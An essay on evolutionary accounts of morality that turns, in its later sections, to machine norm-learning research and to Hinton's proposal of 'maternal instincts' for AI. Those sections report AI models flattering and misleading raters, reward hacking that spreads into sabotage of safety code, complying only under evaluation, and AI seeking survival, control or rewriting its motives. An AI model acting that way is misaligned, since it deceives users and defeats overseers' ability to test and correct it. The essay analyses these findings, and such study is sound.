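Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house, and that morning her father falls ill. If she gives the promise a weight of 3, her friend's inconvenience 2 and her father's need for her 7, she stays with her father, because 7 is more than the other two combined. If her brother can sit with him, the 7 might fall to 4, and she would then go to her friend. She doesn't need a rule for when promises may be broken. Networks of simple connected units, roughly modelled on the brain, can do something similar. Each unit raises or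 lowers the activity of others until the network settles into a state that fits most of the stronger connections.

This describes well how people decide, but the weights already contain a judgment about what ought to matter. If the woman's friend thinks the promise deserves 8, he will reach a different answer, and weighing alone can't show whose numbers are better. Churchland can reply that everyone who has to make a decision already cares about something. Boden adds that a deductive proof that people ought to seek the rewards of company isn't available from science "or from anywhere else, either". That is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Hume's argument.

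G. E. Moore's objection concerns the meaning of "good". In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he called it the naturalistic fallacy to define "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. Against a definition based on evolution, the argument is:

1. If "good" meant "favoured by natural selection", nobody could sensibly ask whether a trait that selection favoured was good.
2. People can sensibly ask this. In a number of species, males probably kill their mates' young by other males because selection favoured it. If biologists found the same tendency in men, we could still ask whether it was good.
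3. Therefore, "good" does not mean "favoured by natural selection".

A defender can answer that this shows only a difference in meaning. "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. But then we need a reason to pick one property over another, and the example of infanticide makes being favoured by selection a poor candidate. Moore's criticism applies better to Herbert Spencer, who thought that evolution led towards richer and more peaceful forms of life, so that more evolved conduct was better. Natural selection has no such direction. Churchland doesn't define "good". She thinks the word has no exact definition and that people learn it from typical examples, as they learn "bird" or "game".

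Some reviewers think Patricia Churchland still confuses explaining moral behaviour with justifying it. Anton Petrenko, in a 2012 review of *Braintrust*, notes that people behave more selfishly when the lights are out. He asks whether we should therefore keep the lights on or adopt a different moral standard for the night. The finding supports neither policy unless we already think selfishness is bad.

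Petrenko also recalls the logician Gottlob Frege's joke about John Stuart Mill, who tried to base arithmetic on our experience of moving objects around. Frege said we are lucky that not everything is nailed down, since otherwise 2 + 1 would not be 3. Petrenko similarly says we should be glad that drug companies have found no profit in reducing our oxytocin receptors, since otherwise care for kin would stop being a moral value. Churchland could reply that such a drug would change what people valued, but that those of us who hadn't taken it could still think they had lost something. That judgment would rely on our values, and no longer on the history of how we got them.

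A reviewer of *Conscience* in The Agonist argues that scientists could explain how humans came to think without settling "what the standards of correct reasoning were". Churchland uses such standards herself when she argues against the utilitarians from logic rather than neuroscience. She borrows the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example that even if all of us should floss our own teeth, it doesn't follow that each of us should floss everyone else's.

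The reviewer is right about reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show that ethics has standards as firm as those of logic. The reviewer recommends that people examine their instincts against the beliefs that still seem reasonable after critical thought, a standard Churchland could accept almost unchanged.

### Beliefs we would have had anyway

A debunking argument claims that the causal origin of a belief removes the reason to hold it. Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you found out that your belief about the battle came from such a pill, you should stop trusting it until you had checked a history book. He thinks that evolution has done something similar to our moral beliefs:

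1. Scientists can explain why people have moral beliefs without assuming that any of those beliefs are true.
2. Someone who learns that a belief came from a process unconnected with its truth has no reason to hold it without further evidence.
3. Therefore, people have no reason to hold their moral beliefs unless they can find further evidence for them.

One reply is that the argument would debunk arithmetic too, since our ability to count also evolved. Joyce answers that evolutionists can't explain why counting was useful without assuming that arithmetic is true. If three leopards go into a thicket and two come out, anyone who concludes that the thicket is safe may get eaten, because 3 − 2 is not 0. But believing that cheating is wrong would have won people partners whether or not it was true, so evolutionists can explain why that belief was useful without assuming that morality is true.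 Joyce concludes only that nobody is justified in holding moral beliefs, whereas the philosopher J. L. Mackie concluded that they are false.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aims a related argument at realists. In her sense, a realist thinks that some things are good, or some acts right, independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. Her argument is:

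1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
3. If there was no relation, most of our value judgements are probably wrong, because they could match the truths only by luck.
4. If selection led people towards the truths, it did so because grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
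5. Therefore, realists must accept either widespread scepticism or bad science.

Street supports her first premise with judgements people make almost everywhere, for example that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return favours. People could have valued the opposite, but creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. She thinks selection shaped simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than finished beliefs, and that humans later added language and reflection. If we had evolved like lions, whose females may soon mate with a male that has killed their cubs, our considered values would probably be different too.

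Street explains why the lack of a relation would be so damaging by imagining someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck.

On the alternative, which Street calls the tracking account, our ancestors saw that they ought to care for their children, and seeing this truth helped them to reproduce. Street proposes that the judgement worked like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, by connecting a situation with a useful response. Parents who thought that they should care for their children did so, and more of their children lived. Her explanation is simpler because it requires no independent moral truths. It is also clearer, because it is hard to say how failing to notice a moral truth would harm someone in the way that failing to notice a predator can.

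Her explanation also covers judgements that many people now reject. Humans have a deep tendency to think outsiders deserve worse treatment. Selection could have favoured this tendency because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment can't explain the tendency by saying that our ancestors grasped a truth.

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, still report the same sensation but no longer mind it. If pain is only the sensation, it's hard to see why it would be bad for a patient who had come to enjoy it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person minds it, its badness depends partly on an attitude. A realist could accept that dependence and define realism more modestly, as the view that pain is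 bad whatever people believe or judge about it.

The premise about natural selection is open to dispute. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses that Joyce and Street rely on, and Heyes's work suggests that people learn much of their moral thinking from one another. But this gives realists only limited help, because, as Street points out, she could make the same argument about any cause that strongly shaped our values, as long as the best explanation of its influence didn't mention moral truths. Upbringing might be such a cause.

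### Three answers to Street

David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg accept that moral truths had no influence on evolution, but think that a third factor connects those truths with our beliefs, just as two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. In Enoch's version, the third factor is survival. Selection leads people to approve of what helps them to survive, so if survival is generally good, much of what they approve of will be good without any need for luck.

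Selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it is, so it is unclear how we know that it is. David Copp's theory has a similar problem. He holds that moral truths concern the codes a society must have to meet its needs, including stable cooperation, so creatures that evolved to cooperate would tend to get those truths roughly right. Street replies that Copp finds this theory plausible because evolution shaped his mind. We have no separate list of moral truths, such as one revealed by God, against which to check our beliefs.

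Enoch's third-factor reply shows how moral beliefs could be reliable if survival is good, but it doesn't help somebody who doubts that survival is good. His defenders can answer that we also have to use our senses to check our eyesight. But biologists explain why eyesight evolved by mentioning the things animals see, whereas Street explains our values without mentioning moral truths.

Other realists reject Street's claim about how far evolution influences us. They argue that people can step back from their inclinations and reason about them, as they do in physics, which nobody evolved to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of human trafficking, which people think is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If those features do make it wrong, people believe it is wrong because they have recognised that it is, and an explanation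 that mentions only evolution and upbringing is incomplete.

Street foresaw this reply and argued that reasoning about values always means testing some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted them all, the judgements used as tests are distorted too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, agrees that moral reflection depends on an earlier-evolved grasp of moral properties.

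But the tools are contaminated only if evolution distorted all our values, and the realist disputes that. Some people think that they should impoverish themselves for distant strangers, or that humans should stop having children. It is hard to see how selection for leaving more descendants could have directly produced those beliefs. One of Darwin's bees, if she had a human mind, might also notice that her sense of duty to kill her brothers came from the way hives reproduce, and then ask whether she had any good reason to kill them.

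This answer weakens Street's first premise, but it doesn't show that reasoning leads to independent truths, because a belief can be free of evolutionary influence and still be false. For example, people who want humanity to die out and people who want it to fill the galaxy may both have reflected carefully.

Street responds by rejecting realism. She thinks that things are good or bad because creatures value them, so nothing was valuable before there was life. On one such view, a judgement is true for a person if it would survive thorough testing against that person's other values and the facts. It is then no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that we think so, because selection gave us the attitude that, after scrutiny, makes the judgement true.

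People can still be wrong about morality on Street's view. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would drop the idea after comparing it with everything else he believes. The drawback is that he is not mistaken if he would keep it. A bee who reflected thoroughly and still felt bound to kill her brothers would be right by her own standards, and there would be no other standard by which she was wrong. Joyce would add that this kind of truth lacks the authority moral judgements are supposed to have, which is to bind people whatever their attitudes. Churchland could accept Street's view more easily than a realist, because she already holds that values come from what animals care about.

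### Family and strangers

Even if values depend on what people care about, most people care much more about some individuals than about others. Churchland's emphasis on attachment makes this a particular problem for her:

1. In Churchland's theory, moral motives grow out of attachment.
2. People are attached to particular individuals and tend to favour them.
3. Duties to strangers require people to consider those they have no bond with, sometimes at a cost to their own families.
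4. Therefore, attachment cannot ground duties to strangers, and it may work against them.

The studies in which oxytocin led people to favour their own group would strengthen the last point if larger samples confirmed them. The Agonist adds that hostility to outsiders also has an evolutionary basis. Yet Churchland condemns the separation of asylum seekers' families at the American border, so she must have some way of choosing between evolved tendencies.

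Churchland accepts some partiality. She repeats the philosopher Clark Glymour's question of whether parents could neglect their own two babies to care for twenty unknown orphans. Generally they could not, and she argues that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. This argument works against an extreme form of utilitarianism, but it has little bearing on ordinary duties to strangers, because most parents can feed their children and also give some money to an orphanage.

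A better reply is that attachment can start moral learning without limiting what people learn. A child who wants a parent's approval can learn a rule that protects children the child dislikes. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer explained how the rules might come to cover more people. Humans inherited concern for their kin and their group, but they also had to defend their conduct to one another. "Because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so a person has to offer reasons that others could accept. Someone who has agreed that everyone's interests within the tribe count equally then needs a reason to exclude outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go.

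An example in Singer's review of Joyce's book suggests how far reasoning alone can take people. Joyce describes a tribe that considers it permissible to kill foreigners, anyone "not descended from the blood of Periboriwa". Singer would ask the elders whether people of other descent may kill members of the tribe in return. If they say yes, they are at least applying one rule to everybody. If they say no, they might explain that their own people are divine or supremely wise. That would also be a general reason, so consistency alone doesn't force them to spare foreigners. For that, they would also have to discover that their people are not divine, or begin to care about someone from outside.

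Singer also uses the debunking argument against partiality. He thinks evolution easily explains many common moral convictions, but not Henry Sidgwick's principle that, other things being equal, one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Selection should have made people favour themselves and their relatives, so he suggests that the principle may come from reason. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this defence of impartial utilitarianism in 2014. The defence has the same difficulty as the general appeal to reasoning, because a principle that selection can't explain may still be false. A defender of special duties to family could also say that people have good reasons for those duties as well as instincts.

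In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell ask whether human nature allows concern for strangers to spread and last. Some conservatives think that evolution made people tribal and that reformers who want equal standing for everybody are therefore bound to fail. The standard evolutionary theories do seem unable to account for concern for people who are not useful partners in cooperation, as Sauer explains in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019). Buchanan and Powell conclude that the theories are incomplete, because people have abolished the Atlantic slave trade and built a movement for human rights.

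Buchanan and Powell propose that the human response to outsiders, like many animal traits, depends on conditions. Some water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only when the water carries chemical signs of a predator. People become tribal when they see signs that outsiders bring disease, compete for resources or threaten the group's unity. When such signs are rare, people can safely include others. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", and they warn that people may lose it if harsh conditions return. A false belief that outsiders are dangerous can have the same effect, which gives politicians a way to revive tribalism even in a safe and wealthy country.

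This is a good answer to the claim that evolution makes wider concern impossible, but a less convincing explanation of why such concern arises. People who feel safe have less reason to attack strangers, but they don't automatically care about them. Many of the Quakers John Woolman argued with were safe and prosperous and still owned slaves. Arguments like his, and sympathy for the people they enslaved, are probably needed as well. Buchanan and Powell also assume that greater inclusion counts as progress, and a theory about when people become inclusive can't establish that.

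### Where the objections apply

Joyce's distinction between kindness and moral judgement concerns how much of morality the explanation covers. If Darwin and Churchland left judgement out, their accounts leave much of what people call morality unexplained. Evidence about how children learn rules could show whether they have explained judgement. Partiality raises a similar factual problem, because people sometimes feel obliged to strangers and attachment alone doesn't explain why.

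Hume's and Moore's arguments apply to claims about what is right, such as Darwin's proposal that the general good of the community be a test of morality, or Churchland's claim that facts about human needs entail that some practices are better than others. Whether parents may put their own children first is also a question about what is right. Neither argument challenges the evolutionary explanation of moral behaviour. Joyce's and Street's debunking arguments can't refute it either, since both assume that something like it is true. They are a problem for people who accept the explanation and also believe in moral truths independent of human attitudes.

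## Machines that learn norms from approval and sanctions

A newcomer to a family that forbids hats at dinner can learn the rule from a frown. Programmers can't write down every such rule for a machine, because there are too many, they differ from group to group, and they change. If people learn norms largely from one another's reactions, machines might be able to do the same. Researchers first tried this in simulated societies whose members started out knowing no norms.

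### Simulated societies

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, put eight agents at a time into a simulated field of berries. Each agent was a separate neural network that learned by reinforcement. Eating a berry earned 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, the poison cut the value of later berries to 1 point. On their own, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries, because they had eaten many other berries by the time the poison took effect, and their learning didn't link the loss to the pink ones.

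The researchers then made pink berries taboo. When an agent ate one, the others saw it change colour. Any agent that zapped it gained 15 points, and the zapped agent lost 35. The penalty came soon after the mistake, like the farmer's frown at a badly planted kernel, and the agents now learned to leave pink berries alone.

A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had called such norms "silly rules" and used a formal model to argue that groups with more of them do better, provided the rules have no downside. The silly rule in the berry field did have one, since agents lost points for eating good food. Yet in the middle stages of training, groups with the silly rule earned more in total than groups with only the useful one. The second taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, because chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill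 whichever rule it has broken. They got better at it, and the whole group learned to avoid the poison sooner.

This may be one reason human societies have so many rules of etiquette. It doesn't explain why anyone began to enforce them, because the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for punishing offenders.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the norms emerge. Each agent used a public record of who had zapped whom to predict what the group would punish. It received a bonus for zapping agents the group would probably punish and a penalty for zapping anyone else. In one game, each colour of berry grew faster the more of the field it filled, so agents did best if they all planted the same colour. Half of them got double points for red berries and the other half for green.

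If agents happened to punish one kind of planting a few times early on, the habit spread until it became a norm. On average these groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners, but some settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. This resembles Darwin's idea that public opinion could make people feel bound by almost any rule. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the agents' earnings rose and then fell unless the researchers stopped them updating their predictions partway through training. One possible reason is that once nobody broke the rule, the agents had no violations left to learn from.

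Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, showed that agents can also learn norms without sanctions. Their learner assumes that other agents like apples and share some set of norms. If one of them walks past apples on someone else's land, a rule against taking those apples becomes more probable. Suppose the learner initially gives the rule a 10 per cent probability, and agents are three times as likely to pass up the apples if the rule exists. Each time the learner sees an agent pass them up, the odds on the rule triple, from 1:9 to 1:3, then 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1. After four observations, the probability is 90 per cent.

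The learner identified most of the five norms in force, from 68 possible ones, within 300 steps, whereas earlier reinforcement-based methods had needed millions. But only about a third of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it sometimes wrongly inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because the others had never let the river get that dirty. People confuse what is common with what is required in much the same way. The learner also tended to miss a real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners, because the farmers had trouble catching the cleaners to pay them.

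Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, that simulated agents learning from scratch can come to favour their own group, and that enough experience removes the bias. Developers train large language models on so much text that the models can already describe thousands of human norms, so researchers began to test whether a model could learn a norm that nobody had written about.

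### A newcomer among strangers

A robot starting work in a care home would have to learn where it can walk without disturbing residents, when it may change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models can work out such norms. A model controls a newcomer in a simple grid world laid out as one of ten places, including a café and a clothing shop. The newcomer has two tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine other agents go about their own business under a norm that nobody explains.

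There are 50 norms, all arbitrary so that the model can't have learned them in training. Some restrict where an agent may go, for example by forbidding one door. Others control how it moves, how it queues (perhaps in a zigzag) or who may use which seats. An agent can always break the norm, but a red X that everybody can see then appears on it for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down the norm it has inferred.

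After that, the newcomer can't revise its conclusion. It faces new tests, half in the same place and half in a place with a different layout. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A newcomer that ignores the norm and takes that route therefore scores zero.

In the familiar place, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent in new places. The smaller models scored close to zero. The tasks were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm.

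The best human performance was 88.0 per cent, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers counted only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25. The figure shows that people can solve the tests, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it probably overstates how well an average person would do.

The models' conclusions improved quickly over the first 50 steps but hardly at all after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and seeing the red X. The conclusions improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model dropped the idea only when it received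 a penalty itself.

Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program also learns by watching, but the language models mostly failed to. A care robot with this weakness would have to offend people before it learned how to behave.

Extra training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves raised its score from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still almost never changed its conclusion after observing other agents. A larger model might improve more.

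Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do. But the test is easier than real life in some ways, because its norms never change and every violation brings an immediate, public penalty.

### Copying the rule and everything else

People often punish without saying what they object to. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn norms from such unexplained punishment. A newcomer model answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by seeing how two other models reasoned. Those models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response."

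A record of past conversations was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote its messages. The newcomer did better when the researchers added a component that looked for norms in the others' messages and edited the newcomer's to match. But this component also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one community the norm required a certain symbol, and the members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component treated all four as required in every message. The copying continued even when the researchers penalised it.

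Children also copy adults' pointless actions. Wynn and colleagues argue that children do this because they think the actions are norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation for the action or when copying has a downside. The models copied even under these conditions.

NormGym included a similar check, with a more encouraging result. The researchers retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100 per cent on six and never treated the habit as the norm. However, these were its easiest norms, and NormGym's red X appears right after the offending move, whereas "No response" could be an objection to anything in the message. Models may be able to separate norms from habits only when it is clear which act caused the sanction.

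### Training on human ratings

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish learning what the norms are from being motivated to follow them. They think motivation is the smaller problem for machines, because designers can often build it in. In their program, for example, the agent loses points for each violation it expects to commit. Developers can't add a motive to a language model so directly, and one of their main methods is to train it on approval.

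First, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1/(1 + e^(b − a))

so an answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. As with the child and the toy, an answer that scores better than expected becomes more likely. Social approval, in the form of a predicted rating, becomes the reward.

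In Adam Smith's terms, ratings reward what people approve of, including flattery, rather than what they ought to approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

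Training on ratings can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers before and after such training. The model got no better at the tasks, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Nobody had asked the model to mislead people, but convincing mistakes earned higher ratings than obvious ones.

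Models graded by automatic tests can learn to cheat them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks with tests it could fool. After learning to fool them, the model also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that fooling the tests was acceptable, it still fooled them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on whether the rewarded act breaks a rule. This is easier to understand if rewards convey a message, as people seem to assume when they praise and blame.

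An agent can also follow the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to cheating a test. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent trained with rewards may learn to create the conditions for one. If the nursery allows children to take any toy that nobody is using, a child could frighten another into dropping a toy and then take it.

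Cheating of this kind at least shows up in behaviour. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training by scores favours compliance that lasts only as long as the evaluation, which is harder to detect. A model that follows the norm only under evaluation earns the same reward as one that always follows it, because the two behave identically whenever they are scored. If the first also gains by breaking the norm at other times, it does better overall. The child who learned to leave toys alone only when adults were in the room had the same incentive.

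The proposed remedy is to build systems that cannot commit the most serious violations, and to rely on trained dispositions and human oversight for cases that need judgement. Building in such limits is sensible for acts that designers can list in advance. But the argument shows only that scores can't distinguish the two kinds of model, not which kind training produces. That depends on how models generalise from the cases they were trained on.

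### Teaching reasons and drilling cases

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of improving that generalisation in older Claude models and tested whether the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

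Someone who knows the reason for a rule can work out what it requires in a new situation, which is harder for someone who has learned only which acts bring punishment. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the model got more varied practice from advice on many different problems than from cases resembling a single test.

*Norms at a Price* holds that a low rate of misbehaviour on a test may just mean that the model has become better at passing it, unless researchers can rule out that the model recognises the test. The separate audits are more informative than the original test, but a model might recognise those too.

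### When the behaviour counts as moral

Suppose training worked and a model behaved well everywhere. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what would justify calling its behaviour moral. Their argument runs:

1. An agent trained by reinforcement learns a policy, a way of choosing acts, that earns as much reward as possible.
2. The reward sets a standard for judging the agent's acts, much as self-interest does for a person's.
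3. Morality is a separate standard, and it can condemn what self-interest recommends.
4. Therefore, the agent's behaviour counts as moral only if there is a separate moral reward function and its policy does well by that function.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply this criterion to three earlier designs. In one, researchers used demonstrations to teach the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. The rewards it learned mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik find no basis for calling its restraint moral, because no part of the reward stands for morality alone.

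The second design does have a moral reward function, but a bizarre one. The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, so it learns to ask first. If the answer is "kill", killing earns the higher reward and counts as moral by its designers' standard.

The third design comes closest to what they want. It uses a separate reward function for each value, so an act can be good in one respect and bad in another. But it always ranks the values in the same order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The design also counts the agent's own success as a moral value and can rank it above some of the others, though never first.

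A language model trained on a single overall rating resembles the Pac-Man agent, because the rating can mix honesty and kindness with good grammar and a pleasant tone. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that training on human feedback equips an agent to behave morally in new surroundings or to justify what it does. The agent could truthfully say only that the act maximised its reward.

The criterion makes clear what "moral" means when applied to a machine. But as the example of killing shows, a separate function can contain any values, and somebody still has to decide which are right. The criterion may also exclude much human behaviour. Nobody has found a separate moral reward in the brain, and Churchland thinks moral rules are weighed together with every other consideration. On her view, a four-year-old who leaves a toy alone partly from sympathy and partly from fear of a scolding is already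 learning to be moral, even though a single value combines the two motives.

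## Proposals to build caring motives into machines

A child who feels sorry for other children has a reason to leave their toys alone even when no adult is there. A machine trained only on ratings and penalties may have no such reason. The accounts of Darwin and Churchland suggest this argument:

1. A frown teaches a child a norm only if the child already cares about other people or their approval.
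2. A machine can learn from penalties without caring about anyone.
3. A learner that cares only about penalties will break a norm whenever it can gain by doing so and escape them.
4. Therefore, a machine trained only on sanctions lacks the motive that keeps people to norms when nobody is watching.

The agents in the berry field bear out the second step, since the researchers had simply written in the cost of being zapped.

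The conclusion doesn't quite follow, however, because a machine trained with penalties doesn't necessarily care about them. Training changes what it tends to do, and the tendency may last after the penalties stop, just as Heyes's Victorian child may keep standing up for adults out of habit. Language models have also learned from a vast amount of writing by people who care about one another, so they may have picked up some considerate habits from that writing rather than from ratings.

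The argument is more convincing for situations that no norm covers yet. NormGym's care robot might learn every rule about doors and seats and still leave a window open beside a shivering resident, because nobody had penalised it for that. A robot that wanted the resident to be comfortable would close the window.

### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to build a caring motive into AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any capable AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people should stop trying to dominate such machines and instead give them "maternal instincts". He said the only case he could point to of a less intelligent party controlling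 a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

Hinton explained the example more fully in an interview that December (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares. Her care doesn't depend on how clever or able the child is. In his picture of the future, "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother".

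The example of a baby controlling its mother is weaker than it sounds. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps. Selection also favoured mothers who cared for their babies because a baby carries half its mother's genes, and machines share no genes with us. Hinton can reply that developers don't need kinship because they choose what to train for. But even in animals, selection didn't make care unconditional. Darwin described swallows that abandon their nestlings when the urge to migrate is stronger than the urge to care for them, and dominant female marmosets sometimes kill their daughters' young.

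Hinton has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to do what he proposes. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records his testimony to a committee that February. When a senator asked how a government might foster maternal instincts in AI, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible." He said that, by contrast, the remedy for climate change is known, and guessed that 1 per cent of AI researchers or fewer were working on maternal instincts. Later he told the committee to "build in maternal instincts if we can figure out how to do that".

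In September he said that the main concern of current AI systems is whatever goal people give them, "not our well-being" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). His proposal is therefore a research aim that does not specify a method.

### Machines that can rewrite themselves

A machine able to change its own code could remove any instinct its designers gave it. In Las Vegas, Hinton said that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want us to die. In December he compared them to human mothers, most of whom wouldn't switch off their instinct even if it made life easier, because they know their child would suffer.

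By October 2026 Hinton sounded less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, relying on a report by the news agency EFE, says he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive such changes. The two positions are compatible, since a machine that truly cared might want to go on caring even though nobody knew how to build one.

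Hinton argues that a machine will judge any change to its motives by the motives it already has. That is plausible, but it protects only one of the three motives he finds in mothers. A mother who merely couldn't bear the crying would welcome earplugs, and one who nurtured for the sake of the hormones would take them as a pill. Only a mother who wants the baby to be well has a reason to refuse both. By the same reasoning, if training had mistakenly left a machine wanting people to look contented, it would preserve that motive just as carefully.

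Motives can also change without a decision. A machine might gradually lose its care through further learning, or fail to pass it on when it designs a successor. Hinton allows that there could be a "rogue AI mother" and thinks other AI mothers would have to control her. This would work only if the others didn't share her fault, and machines built by the same method might well share it.

### Overprotection, favouritism and the word "maternal"

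A machine that looked after people as if they were babies might leave them little to decide. Christian (2025) recalls E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small apartments, meet through holograms and have a machine provide for their needs. In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

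A defender of Hinton's proposal would say that good parents let a toddler fall over while it learns to walk. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also suggests looking to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for help with aligning machines, and part of their job is to make themselves less necessary. But parents step back because the child will soon manage alone, whereas the people in Hinton's proposal never catch up with the machine that mothers them. That machine would have to respect people's choices even when it could choose better for them, which we expect from a friend more than from an infant's mother.

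Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, proposed an alternative that leaves people in charge. illuminem reports that he would hard-wire both "submission to humans" and "empathy" into machines, along with simple rules such as not running people over. People could then tell an overprotective machine to stop. Designers would still have to decide which drive takes priority when one person orders the machine to hurt another. Hinton also doubts that a much cleverer machine would stay submissive.

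Mothers also favour their own children. A machine devoted to its user might help that user cheat everyone else, and one devoted to a single country could be worse. Hinton's answer would be to have the machine care for all of humanity as a mother cares for her baby. Nobody would then be left out, but people's interests conflict, and the machine would have to settle their disputes. Concern for each person would not be enough to determine who had taken too much. The machine would also need norms of fairness, as human parents do when two children want the same toy.

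Boran objects that the metaphor is sexist, though not necessarily intentionally, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She adds that critics regard the maternal instinct as largely a myth.

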